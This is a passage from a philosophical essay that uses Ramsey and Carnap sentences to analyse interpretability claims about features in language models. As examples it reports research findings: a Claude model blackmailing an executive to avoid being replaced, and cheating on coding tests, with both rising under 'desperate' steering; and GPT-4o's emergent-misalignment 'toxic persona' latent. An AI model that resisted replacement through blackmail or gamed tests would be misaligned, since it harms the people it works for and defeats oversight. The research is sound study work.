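The variable replaces the feature, while the model, the layer, the test texts and the rules for judging whether a text or an output involves the concept stay fixed. The proof of collapse no longer works, because A is a set of prompts, which cannot be raised. The claim may still assert little, since it becomes easier to satisfy as more kinds of function are allowed to serve as X.

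### Steering claims

A steering claim describes how changing a feature affects the output. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) provide an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also appear in neutral text, which left one vector for each emotion.

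They then tested an earlier version of the model in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 0.05 times the usual size of the activations raised the rate to 72 percent, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered the rate to zero.

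A first attempt at removing the name might be "there is a direction such that adding it raises blackmail from 22 to 72 percent and subtracting it lowers blackmail to zero". This is a real claim about the network, but desperation has dropped out of it. A direction that stood for ruthlessness could make it true just as well. To keep the connection with desperation, the evidence about what activates the vector has to go inside the same "there is":

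> There is a direction such that activations extend far along it in text about desperate people, adding it to the activations raises the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 percent, and subtracting it lowers the rate to zero.

The rewrite replaces only the name of the direction. It keeps "desperate people" and "blackmail" because these terms describe text, and readers can judge whether they apply. It also keeps the layers, the scenario and the steering strengths.

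Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model while it attempted coding tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. Raising the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one example, the steered model cheated without showing desperation in its writing, so a reader of the transcript would have no reason to connect the cheating with the blackmail. Using the same name in both claims connects them by attributing both behaviors to one direction. With two separate prefixes, one direction could be responsible for the blackmail and an unrelated one for the cheating.

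### The "toxic persona" feature, step by step

A published claim usually combines several findings of these kinds. One example is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model further on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions.

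Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer to find out what had changed inside the models. They ranked and numbered the latents by how much their average activity on 44 test prompts rose after the bad training. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was latent #10, which had no other name until Wang and colleagues read the texts that activated it most. They then called it the "toxic persona" latent and interpreted it as representing a simulated character with consistent traits.

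Rewriting the claim starts with choosing the observation vocabulary. Here it has to include terms for activations, texts, and outputs with and without intervention. It also includes "misaligned", which Wang and colleagues apply using a GPT-4o grader that follows a written rubric. The theoretical term is "toxic persona feature", understood as something GPT-4o itself uses to represent a toxic persona. Latent #10, like the code-error latent, is not theoretical in this vocabulary.

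*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates two meanings of "feature": the vehicle (the part inside the network) and the content (what that part is about). In the Ramsey sentence, a variable replaces the term for the vehicle, while the words for the content stay. But "represents", which connects the two, is also a theoretical term. Replacing it with a variable too would give "there is an X, and there is some relation between X and toxic characters", which is true of practically anything. It is better to spell out what the representing consists of. The same paper describes a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. For a feature, that suggests evidence about both what activates it and what it does.

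The second step is to list the postulates. Slightly simplified, Wang and colleagues' main findings are these:

1. The feature's average activity on the test prompts rises more in every misaligned version of GPT-4o they examined than in any of the aligned versions.
2. It is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and it is also strongly active on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a persona.
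3. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations makes the model give misaligned answers.
4. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned versions makes them less misaligned.

The first two are about reading the feature from the activations, and the last two are about changing it. A sparse autoencoder does these jobs with different lists of numbers. The encoder weights give the latent's activity, and the decoder vector is the direction added in steering. The single name "toxic persona" therefore becomes two variables, f for the function that reads the feature and d for the direction that changes it:

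$$\exists f\,\exists d\;\,[\,P_1(f) \wedge P_2(f) \wedge P_3(d) \wedge P_4(d) \wedge L(f,d)\,]$$

P₁ to P₄ are the four findings. L is a linking condition, that adding d to an activation raises the value of f. L is easy to leave unstated when a single name covers both f and d, but without it the sentence would make two unrelated claims, that something in the network is active on villainous speech and that some direction makes the model misaligned. L is the weakest condition that would link them. Geiger and colleagues' translation provides a stronger link, because the experimenter reads and sets the same coordinate.

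In words, the Ramsey sentence is that GPT-4o has something that responds to villainous speech, becomes more active when bad training makes the model misaligned, and increases or decreases misalignment when someone turns it up or down. Wang and colleagues' evidence for this is latent #10. If latent #10 fits this description, the sentence is true, because it requires only one thing that does.

The last step is the Carnap sentence, which brings the name back: if anything fits the description, the toxic persona feature does.

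The number of realisers depends on how much the description includes. All ten latents that Wang and colleagues selected fit the third and fourth findings, including one labelled "sarcasm/satire" and another labelled "understatement". The second finding rules out some of these, and further results narrow the description again. Steering with latent #10 made the model recommend more illegal actions but did not reduce its factual accuracy, while steering with the "sarcasm/satire" latent did. Someone who wants the name to refer only to latent #10 has good reason to include results like these.

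### One feature driving another

A claim that one feature drives another has two theoretical terms, so its Ramsey sentence needs two variables. Here is a version with a condition about the output:

> There are an X and a Y such that X is high on one kind of text, Y is high on another, raising X raises Y, and setting Y to the values it takes when X is raised changes the output as much as raising X does.

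Both features become variables. The two kinds of text and the measure of the output stay fixed, and so does "drives", because it is explained in terms of interventions. Nobody can split the sentence into separate claims about X and Y, because the last two conditions mention both.

The final condition comes from what Geiger and colleagues call causal mediation. Suppose raising X increases the rate of harmful answers from 10 to 60 percent. The experimenter then leaves X alone and sets Y to the values it had when X was raised. If the rate is again 60 percent, Y accounts for the whole effect. If it is only 30 percent, some of the effect must depend on something besides Y. In path patching, a related method, the experimenter changes X but lets the change reach only chosen parts of the network, which can test whether X affects Y directly or through something else.

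This only works if Y comes later in the computation than X. Wang and colleagues' ten latents all come from the same layer, so none of them can cause another within a single pass through the network. Steering with latent #10 might still change the other latents' readings immediately, because the ten directions are more alike than random ones, and adding one also moves the activation some way along the others. That change would be a result of geometry, so it would be a mistake to report it as one feature causing another. Wang and colleagues avoid this mistake, and write that understanding how these latents interact may require an analysis of circuits.

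### The same feature in two models

"The same feature occurs in both models" can mean at least two things, and the difference is in the order of the quantifiers. Let Th_M[X] be the claim that X does everything the theory requires in model M, and let ∀M mean "for every model M in the group":

$$\exists X\,\forall M\;\mathrm{Th}_M[X] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \forall M\,\exists X\;\mathrm{Th}_M[X]$$

The first formula means that a single X fills the role in every model. The second means that every model has some X that fills it, possibly a different one in each. The first implies the second but not the reverse, just as every door in a building can have a key without any one key opening them all.

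Wang and colleagues have evidence for the first kind of claim. The misaligned models in their steering experiments all started as GPT-4o, so a single list of numbers can serve as a direction in all of them. They found their latents worked across several of these models. Here the variable stands for one direction, and the group of models is fixed.

Models with separate origins cannot share a direction, because a direction in one model is a list of numbers that has no particular meaning in another, and the other model's activations may not even have the same length. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment in four models with public weights. The training that made the models misaligned strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and the personas people use to get around safety training. Steering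 with single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62 percent of cases, and it brought misaligned models back almost to normal. This is evidence that each model has something that fits a similar description.

The second kind of claim is a set of separate claims, one for each model. It connects the features in different models only through the description they all fit. To assert more, a researcher has to add a claim that links them, for example that X in the first model and Y in the second are active on the same texts. Results from one model can then be applied to the other, as they were in the two studies of the villain feature. If a new kind of prompt activates X in the first model, it should activate Y in the second and produce whatever effects Y has there.

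Universality is the general idea that different models contain the same features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all models necessarily converge on the same basic units, from a weak one, in which features depend on the task, data and architecture, so models that are similar in these respects develop similar features. Rewritten without feature names, both are claims that every model in some group has a realiser for each description in a given set. The group is much larger in the strong version. The paper relies on the weak version, because it examines Anthropic's claims about its own models by testing the open model Llama 3.1-8B. The results bear on Anthropic's models only if Llama has similar features.

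### Claims that no such feature exists

Denying that a feature exists means negating a Ramsey sentence. "There is no X that fits the description" is equivalent to "every X fails to fit it", so the denial covers every candidate, including those nobody has examined, and a single realiser would refute it.

If only behaviour is observable, this rewriting badly misstates claims that a feature doesn't exist. "No feature leads from villain prompts to harmful answers" becomes "there is no X with A ⊆ X ⊆ B", where A is the set of villain prompts and B is the set of prompts that get harmful answers. This is equivalent to "at least one villain prompt does not get a harmful answer". A single harmless answer would then prove that the feature doesn't exist, which is not what anyone means by saying that a model has no villain feature.

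Allowing X to be any function of the activations causes the opposite problem. Suppose the claim is that nothing in the activations distinguishes texts about sad characters from texts about calm ones. For any finite collection of such texts, each with different activations, X can be a table that lists each text's activations beside the correct answer. This table is a function of the activations, and it classifies every text correctly. A claim of absence that covers all functions is therefore false for almost any collection of texts, so it can be worth making only about a narrower range of functions. Widening the range also makes it easier for a claim of existence to be true.

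Sofroniew and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for a lasting emotional state. Their emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text, and they wanted to know whether the model also constantly represents how a particular character feels, even while the character is talking about something else. They trained a linear classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, using dialogues that included some where the speaker hid the emotion and some where it never came up. On dialogues it had not seen, the classifier was right 39 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent for guessing.

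They did not accept this as a realiser, although it looks like one. When they ran the classifier's directions on a large collection of ordinary documents, activity was very low, and the passages with the most activity had little emotional content. They suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of its training dialogues. The candidate could tell the emotions apart in new dialogues of the same kind, but it did not meet the second condition, responding to emotion in ordinary text. If the description had included only the first condition, they would have had to report that the state exists.

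Their result counts against a linear record of each character's lasting emotional state in the activations they examined. They concluded that if the model does have such a state for each character, it is probably stored in one of two other ways. It could be in the activations but in a form that no single direction captures, or it could be in the vectors that attention heads use to look up information from earlier in the text.

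At the end of *Theories*, Ramsey considered a similar question, whether there is a planet of the size and shape of a teapot. He distinguished three possibilities: experience will show that there is such a teapot, that there isn't, or nothing either way. He therefore rejected reading the question as "will experience reveal such a teapot?", which would make the answer no unless one turned up. A failed search for a feature is often the third kind of result, and people who report it as "the model has no such feature" treat it as the second. Ramsey added that if no experiment could settle the question, it would lose its meaning unless a new axiom restored it, such as one about which orbits are possible for planets. For features, the corresponding axiom would be a rule about which functions of the activations may count as features.

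## The view that feature names add only convention

If Wang and colleagues had called their "toxic persona" feature "feature A" instead, their findings would be just as true. On Carnap's view, the same goes for every theoretical name, because the Ramsey sentence carries all of a theory's factual content and the name is a convention. If several things fit the theory's description, it doesn't matter which of them gets the name.

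One argument for this is that a theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observable consequences, so no observation can refute one and spare the other. A second argument concerns degrees of belief. The theory is equivalent to its Ramsey sentence and its Carnap sentence together, and Carnap wrote in 1963 that the Carnap sentence should have probability 1, because it is only a rule about words. It follows that

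$$P(\mathrm{Th}) = P(R(\mathrm{Th}) \wedge C(\mathrm{Th})) = P(R(\mathrm{Th}))$$

Someone who is 80 percent sure that something in GPT-4o fits the description should therefore be 80 percent sure of the theory with the name in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which makes this argument on Carnap's behalf, adds that the two claims give any prediction the same probability, whatever other evidence we combine them with.

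### Why the choice of realiser might not matter

If the description includes only the two steering results, both latent #10 and the "sarcasm/satire" latent fit it. Whether the toxic persona feature makes the model less accurate then depends on which latent the name refers to. But the effects of both are already known, and we would learn nothing more about GPT-4o by giving the name to latent #10. An engineer monitoring "the toxic persona feature" needs to know which latent to watch, but its index number is enough for that.

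A name that already has a meaning, like the germ the doctor had seen under a microscope, does add something factual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Carnap's behalf that the earlier theory, Th\*, then belongs inside the Ramsey sentence too:

$$\exists X\,(\mathrm{Th}^{*}[X] \wedge \mathrm{Th}[X])$$

After that, the name again has nothing factual left to add.

### How a claim about numbers can be factual

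Carnap accepted Hempel's point that a Ramsey sentence still asserts the existence of hypothetical entities, but replied that in his version these are numbers, classes of numbers, classes of those classes and so on, rather than atoms or electrons. He insisted that the result is still "obviously a factual sentence", because it is about how observable events are correlated with the numbers.

A claim that there is a number meeting some condition can be false, even though numbers exist whatever happens in the world. For example, the claim that there is a number of dollars that every café in town charges for a coffee is about the cafés, and it is false if one charges 4 dollars and another charges 5. In the same way, the groups of villagers exist no matter who is ill, but the doctor's Ramsey sentence can still be false.

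As a matter of mathematics, infinitely many functions map GPT-4o's activations to a number. But whether any of them returns high values on villainous speech, and higher values after bad training, is a fact about GPT-4o, at least if the description is demanding enough that some models would not satisfy it.

In 1939 Carnap wrote that a physicist cannot translate the symbol ψ in quantum mechanics into everyday language, but knows how to use it to derive predictions, and that this is the only kind of understanding science needs. A researcher who knows what activates a feature and what changing it does would understand the feature in the same sense.

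### Friedman on truth and empirical adequacy

Realists hold that a successful theory is true, including its claims about things nobody can observe. Instrumentalists treat it as a tool for predicting observations. Carnap wanted to stay neutral between them. In 1966 he wrote that calling a theory a reliable instrument is "essentially the same as saying that the theory is true". He revised the passage shortly before his death, after a letter from the philosopher Grover Maxwell. In the new version, he replaced the question "Are theoretical entities real?" with whether to prefer a scientific language that contains theoretical terms. He preferred to keep the terms and regarded this as a practical decision.

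Friedman (2012), in *Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism*, argues that Carnap succeeded in staying neutral. On his reading, Carnap leaves no gap between a theory's empirical adequacy, which means being right about everything observable, and its truth. The reason is Carnap's epsilon definition of theoretical names, from which the Carnap sentence follows by logic. Since the theory also entails its Ramsey sentence, anyone who adopts the definition must accept that the two are equivalent:

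$$\mathrm{Th} \leftrightarrow R(\mathrm{Th})$$

For Carnap, a theory's Ramsey sentence expresses its empirical adequacy, so an adequate theory is true. Friedman adds that adequacy must include the inductive connections a theory makes between observations, because a theory's Ramsey sentence can be false even when all the theory's observational consequences are true.

Then an instrumentalist who calls the toxic persona theory a reliable guide to GPT-4o's behaviour does not contradict a realist who calls it true. Carnap's only condition was that the instrumentalist must not also deny that the theoretical entities exist.

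Psillos objects that this makes it far too easy for a theory to be true. If the variables can take any value, he argues, it becomes trivial that there are electrons, although an adequate theory of electrons could obviously be false. This objection goes back to the mathematician M. H. A. Newman in 1928. Friedman, who had already defended Carnap against it in *Carnap on Theoretical Terms* (2009), answers that it assumes a theory has factual content beyond its adequacy, which Carnap denied. That makes Carnap's position consistent, but it gives people who share Psillos's intuition no reason to abandon that intuition. *Structural realism without metaphysics* looks for a middle ground by attributing to Carnap an unorthodox realism about structure.

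Carnap's definition lets scientists add postulates to a theory, but it works less well when they withdraw them. Interpretability researchers do this when, for example, a latent with a tidy label turns out to be active on unrelated text. They then want to say that they were wrong about that feature. If nothing fits the old description, Carnap's definition does not settle which feature that was, and Friedman acknowledges that Carnap's remarks in the Santa Barbara lecture do not cover radical revisions. Unlike physicists studying electrons, researchers who study latents can still identify a latent by its index number, which does not depend on the label.

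### What van Fraassen and realists would add

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, the best-known recent defender of a view close to instrumentalism, in 1980 dismissed technical devices such as Ramsey and Carnap sentences as "solutions to purely self-generated problems". Yet van Fraassen holds that scientists should assert that the observable phenomena fit into some abstract model of the theory, and Friedman finds this assertion almost identical to the Ramsey sentence.

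They disagree about what the theory means. Van Fraassen thinks that "electron" refers to electrons in the ordinary way, so a theory of electrons can be false even if it is right about everything observable. He recommends accepting a successful theory, which involves believing that it is empirically adequate, without believing the rest. Standard realists agree with him about what the theory means but think scientists should believe all of it.

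| | Carnap | Van Fraassen | Standard realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an empirically adequate theory be false? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the Carnap sentence be false? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What should we believe about a successful theory? | That it is true, which comes to the same as its being adequate | That it is adequate | That it is true |

Suppose GPT-4o represents personas with a curved surface among its activations, and latent #10 is a straight direction that runs close to part of it. Latent #10 fits all four of Wang and colleagues' findings, so the Ramsey sentence is true. A realist who uses "toxic persona feature" for whatever GPT-4o itself uses will take the name to refer to the curved surface. But no single direction captures the surface, so the two findings about adding and subtracting a direction are false of it. The theory is then false while its Ramsey sentence is true, which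 makes the Carnap sentence false, even though every experiment came out as described. Van Fraassen would agree that this is possible and suspend judgment on whether it is so.

Carnap would answer that the name got its meaning from the four findings, so there was never a curved surface that it could fail to refer to. If the surface affects the result of any experiment, the realist can add that effect to the theory.

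The realist also has to explain how the name became attached to the surface. People can name a tiger by pointing at one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of where anyone would point to name the property of being an electron. Interpretability researchers can point to a latent, but this does not help the realist much, because pointing to latent #10 names that latent, and the realist wanted to name whatever lies behind it.

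### Two teams with different dictionaries

Suppose two teams study a model whose activation at some layer is two numbers, a and b. The first team uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and reports that the model refuses a request exactly when the strengths of two features, F and G, add up to more than 3. The second team uses (1, 1) and (1, −1) and reports that the model refuses exactly when a single feature, H, is above 1.5. The teams seem to disagree about whether refusal depends on one feature or two.

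F has strength a and G has strength b. H is the number of parts of (1, 1) in the activation, which is (a + b)/2. The two conditions are therefore the same:

$$a + b > 3 \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \frac{a+b}{2} > 1.5$$

If we remove the feature names and keep the directions, both theories assert that the model refuses exactly when a + b is more than 3. For the activation (3, 1), the first team adds 3 and 1 to get 4, the second calculates that H is 2, and both predict a refusal.

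The teams will also agree about interventions. If the second team sets H to zero, (3, 1) becomes (1, −1). The first team has no single feature to switch off, but it can make the same change by lowering F and G by 2 each. Both teams then predict that the model will not refuse. On Carnap's view, the teams have chosen different languages and have no factual dispute, though they can still argue about which language is more convenient.

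Real dictionaries seldom match this well. They leave part of the activations unexplained, and two dictionaries that leave out different parts can lead to different predictions.

Agreement about past experiments is also not enough to give two theories the same Ramsey sentence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Briefly silencing the region disrupts singing immediately, which suggests that the bird needs the region to sing. But after permanent damage to the region, the singing recovers. Two theories of the region could agree about the first experiment and disagree about the second, so their full Ramsey sentences would differ. Language models raise a similar problem because later components can partly compensate when an experimenter removes an attention head.

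Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as an empirical hypothesis. Carnap could accept this wherever the choice changes a prediction. Hu and colleagues also consider the latents of sparse autoencoders underdetermined as mechanisms, because the same activity can be decomposed in other ways. If two decompositions agree about everything observable, Carnap would find the choice between them no more worrying than the choice between miles and kilometres.

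### Whether activations suit the mathematical reading

Many people find it hard to accept that an electron could be a mathematical object, and realists insist that electrons are concrete physical things. The idea seems more plausible for features. Activations and directions are both lists of numbers, and a function that reads a feature from the activations is clearly a mathematical object too.

Such a function also has a value for activations that no text has produced, and steering claims require such values. Carnap usually let his variables range over plain classes, but in a letter to the philosopher Herbert Feigl he sketched a version in which they range over concepts that apply across possible situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these concepts can also be mathematical objects, because they are functions from possible situations to values.

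This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a chip is as concrete as an electron. Engineers interpret some of the chip's electrical states as numbers. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector to Claude's activations, they changed electrical states, which changed the text the model produced. The vector, as a list of numbers, caused none of this. Every list of that length would exist even if nobody had ever built a computer, including lists that have nothing to do with how Claude works. A realist can therefore still ask which lists correspond to something the physical computation depends on.

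Carnap would again tell the realist to include the dependence in the description, as claims about interventions. It does help here that activations are like numbers. To treat electrons mathematically, Carnap had to replace physical things with numbers, and critics could object that this left out the physical things. In a neural network, engineers have already assigned the numbers, and nobody disputes the assignment. Two kinds of chip can also run the same model with different electrical states but the same numbers, apart from rounding. This is a good reason to describe features using the numbers, but it doesn't show which descriptions pick out features.

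### How researchers describe features

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to find out which philosophical positions machine learning researchers implicitly take on the structures inside neural networks. Culcu searched four databases for widely cited papers published between 2005 and 2025, narrowed 27 of them to 5, and classified those 5 using three questions. Does the paper treat components such as neurons as things in their own right, or only as nodes in a set of relations? Does it treat structure as something researchers discover or impose? If they discover it, does the paper treat it as a pattern in particular data or as an abstract mathematical object?

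| Position | What it holds | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Structural idealism | People impose structures on experience in order to organise and predict it | 3 |
| Non-eliminative structuralism | Things exist, but their place in an abstract structure defines them | 1 |
| Eliminative structuralism | Only structures exist, and things are just nodes in them | 1 |
| Structural realism | Structures exist in nature and science discovers them | 0 |

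Culcu concludes that machine learning has overwhelmingly adopted a pragmatic, instrumentalist outlook, but five papers cannot support such a broad conclusion. One person did all the coding and chose the papers partly because they were understandable without specialist knowledge. The most recent is from 2020, before researchers began to use sparse autoencoders on large language models. The classification of Zachary Lipton's paper on interpretability also relies on a passage about why people want interpretations, which does not by itself establish a view of what the structures inside a network are. Even a reliable result would not show that researchers agree with Carnap, because he would have asserted neither that people impose these structures nor that nature contains them.

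More recent interpretability papers often use the language of hypotheses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats the description of a feature as a hypothesis about its behaviour, and warns that finding the feature again in other dictionaries does not validate its supposed meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the field "empirical mathematics", in which researchers propose internal variables, derive predictions from them and test these by intervening. This is close to Carnap's picture, with mathematical objects justified by observable results. But a realist could describe the same procedure as a way of finding out what is really there.

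Barez and colleagues separate features from their names, as Carnap would have liked. They allow that a network may use concepts people have no words for, so a claim that such a concept exists would have to be made without naming it. They also regard findings about mechanisms as the best current explanation, because several explanations can fit all the available evidence. Their example is a series of papers on small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as adding hours on a clock. Chughtai and colleagues explained in 2023 how these networks work. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that covers them. New evidence and better methods of analysis advanced the debate, so it was about more than which language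 to use.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a latent can have a clear, coherent interpretation even though the model makes no causal use of it. Carnap could accept this warning too, because an intervention can reveal whether the model uses the latent, and the result can go into the Ramsey sentence. But he could not accept that a latent might pass every possible test of this kind and still not be the feature the theory describes.

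## The objection that bare existence claims are nearly empty

Critics object that Carnap's 1958 account of the Ramsey sentence makes it too easy for a theory to be true. The objection was first made thirty years earlier, against Bertrand Russell. In 2025, machine learning researchers proved a theorem that raises much the same problem for claims that a neural network implements an algorithm.

### Newman's argument against Russell

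In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that all we can know about the unperceived world is its structure. In one of his examples, we hear notes of different pitches. We may assume that their causes also form a series, ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch, but we cannot know what that property is like in itself.

Suppose someone hears four notes, each with its own unheard cause. Russell's claim is then that some relation puts the four causes in a line. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are the right number of them. Any four things, whatever they are, can be ordered in a line in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). So from "some relation puts the causes in a line" we learn only that there are four causes.

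For Russell, a relation was just a set of ordered pairs. Four things form 16 ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among them. Exactly 24 of these relations put the four things in a line, whatever the things are.

The same method works for any structure. Suppose a map has a dot for each person in a town and a line between the dots of people who know each other. If we match the dots one to one with any other things, and count two things as related whenever a line joins their dots, those things have the same structure as the town. Newman concluded that if we know only the structure of the unperceived world, we know only how many things are in it. He thought this was clearly wrong, because people need evidence to settle some questions about structure, such as whether matter consists of atoms.

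Russell could have answered that a mere list of pairs isn't a real relation. To block this answer, Newman took four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that links a to each of the others. Listing the three pairs would define only a "fictitious" relation. But the relation "named by letters of different alphabets" links a to the same three objects without listing anything, and a similar way of naming objects works for any number of them and any structure. Russell could then only require that the relation be "important", and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of the world.

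Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, which Demopoulos and Friedman quote in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, a later version of their 1985 paper. He admitted that his statements about structure were "either false or trivial", and added that he had always assumed we know one relation directly, because things we perceive can be next to things we don't perceive in space and time. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed letter is missing a crucial "not".

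### Ketland's theorem about Ramsey sentences

A Ramsey sentence keeps the observation terms, so it asserts more than how many things there are, but it can still lose much of the original claim's content. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* uses the example "Max Born is the grandfather of Olivia Newton-John", about the physicist and the singer. If we replace "grandfather" with a variable, we get "there is a relation that Max Born bears to Olivia Newton-John", which would be true of any two people.

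Demopoulos and Friedman applied Newman's argument to whole theories. They argued that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence follows from logic and set theory, as long as the world contains the right number of things. They complained that this "trivializes physics". Friedman later defended Carnap against the objection.

Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, turned their claim into a precise theorem and found that it needed a small correction. We can see how the theorem works with a theory about the four notes:

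- Each note has exactly one cause, and no two notes share a cause.
- "Faster than" puts the causes in a line.
- One note is higher than another exactly when its cause is faster.

The notes are observable, and so is the relation "higher than". The causes are hidden. "Faster than" relates hidden things to each other, and "is the cause of" relates hidden things to notes. Ketland replaces the names of both kinds of relation with variables, so the Ramsey sentence has the form

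$$\exists Y\,\exists Z\;\Theta(O, Y, Z)$$

Here Θ is the theory, O stands for the observational relations, Y for relations between observable and hidden objects, and Z for relations among hidden objects. The theorem assumes that the theory has finitely many postulates, that every object is either observable or hidden, and that observation terms apply only to observable objects. It also assumes that Y and Z can be any relations of the right kind, including ones that nobody could describe except by listing pairs.

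A model of a theory is a collection of things and relations that makes the theory true. A model is empirically correct if its observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the real world. The theorem is that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with as many hidden things as the real world has.

One half of the proof is immediate. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations among the real things satisfy the theory. The real things and those relations then form a model, which must be empirically correct and the right size.

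The other half uses Newman's method. Suppose for simplicity that the world has four hidden things. We can build a model of the theory about the notes by using the numbers 1 to 4 as the causes, making 1 the cause of the lowest note and so on, and reading "faster than" as "greater than". We then match the numbers one to one with the four hidden things, in any way, and copy the relations across. Since 3 is greater than 2 in the model, the thing matched with 3 is "faster" than the thing matched with 2. The copy has the same structure as the model, so it also satisfies the theory. Some relations among the real things therefore satisfy the theory, which is what the Ramsey sentence asserts.

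This Ramsey sentence would be false if listeners heard the first note as higher than the second, the second as higher than the third, and the third as higher than the first, because no ordering of causes along a line could match what they heard. It would also be false if there were fewer than four hidden things. But physicists who say that higher notes come from faster vibrations mean more than that. The Ramsey sentence would be true even if sound had nothing to do with vibration, provided that pitch behaved as it does and there were at least four hidden things of some kind.

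Demopoulos and Friedman's claim needs a correction, because true observational consequences are not quite enough. Ketland illustrates this with a theory of arithmetic with an extra term. For each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the theory implies that the number lacks a certain property, but it also implies that some number has it. All its consequences in ordinary arithmetic are true. Yet no model of it can contain only the ordinary numbers, because some further "number" must have the property. Ketland expects a scientific example of this gap to depend on whether there are infinitely many observable things.

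The theorem also depends on a rather artificial division between observable and hidden things. Ketland points out that this division requires splitting "part of" into three relations: one between observable things (a thumb and a hand), one between a hidden thing and an observable one (a blood cell and a thumb), and one between hidden things (a molecule and a blood cell).

Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, argues that a Ramsey sentence is true only if the theory has an empirically correct model, so it is a mistake to say, as people sometimes do, that Newman showed the sentence to be only about how many things there are. He objects instead that someone who believes only a theory's Ramsey sentence believes little more than van Fraassen recommends, so the position is not the modest form of realism that its supporters wanted.

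The villain feature was already an example of this collapse, because its Ramsey sentence amounted only to a claim about prompts and answers. Neither Newman nor Ketland discussed neural networks, but if only behaviour on ordinary inputs counts as observable, Newman's objection applies fully to interpretability claims. Interventions seemed to avoid the objection, because they test what happens when someone changes the network's activations.

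### What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to use interventions to give existence claims content. In this approach, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network has the same effects as making the corresponding changes to the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition based on earlier ones by Beckers and Halpern and by Geiger and colleagues.

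One of their tasks is to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with a phrase like "Kristi gave it to". The right answer here is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one variable between input and output, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If the giver was named first, the algorithm outputs the second name, and otherwise it outputs the first.

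To match this algorithm with a network, we need three things:

- **An alignment map**, φ, which is an invertible translation like the one Geiger and colleagues require. At each layer, it gives the activation the same number of new coordinates.
- **A place for each variable.** Each variable in the algorithm gets some coordinates of its own, and the rest stay unused.
- **A way to read each variable**, which is a function from its coordinates to its value.

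Together these give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. In slightly simplified notation, the algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if there is a translation τ of this kind such that, for every input x and every allowed intervention I,

$$\tau\big(N(x, I)\big) = A\big(x, \omega(I)\big)$$

On the left, we run the network on x with the intervention I and then translate its state. On the right, we run the algorithm on x with ω(I), the corresponding intervention on its variables. The two must give the same result. Every state of the algorithm must also correspond to some state of the network. The translation leaves inputs unchanged and treats the network's most probable answer as its output. Making no intervention is also allowed, so the network and the algorithm must match on ordinary inputs too.

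In practice, researchers count an intervention as "allowed" only if it sets a variable's coordinates to values that the network itself reaches on some input, perhaps after earlier interventions of the same kind.

The standard test is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on the sentence about Juana and Kristi, where the second-named person is the giver, and on another sentence that names Ana and then Ben, where Ana is the giver. They translate both activations, replace the first run's coordinates for the "who gave" variable with those from the second, translate the result back, and let the network finish. The same swap in the algorithm makes Juana the giver, so the algorithm outputs "Kristi". The network passes if it also outputs "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

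Researchers usually find the map φ by training it. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust φ until the network's outputs match the algorithm's after as many swaps as possible.

Under this definition, to claim that a network implements an algorithm is to claim that some alignment map makes the two match. This is an existence claim, like a Ramsey sentence, so how much it asserts depends on which maps are allowed.

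### Why a suitable map always exists

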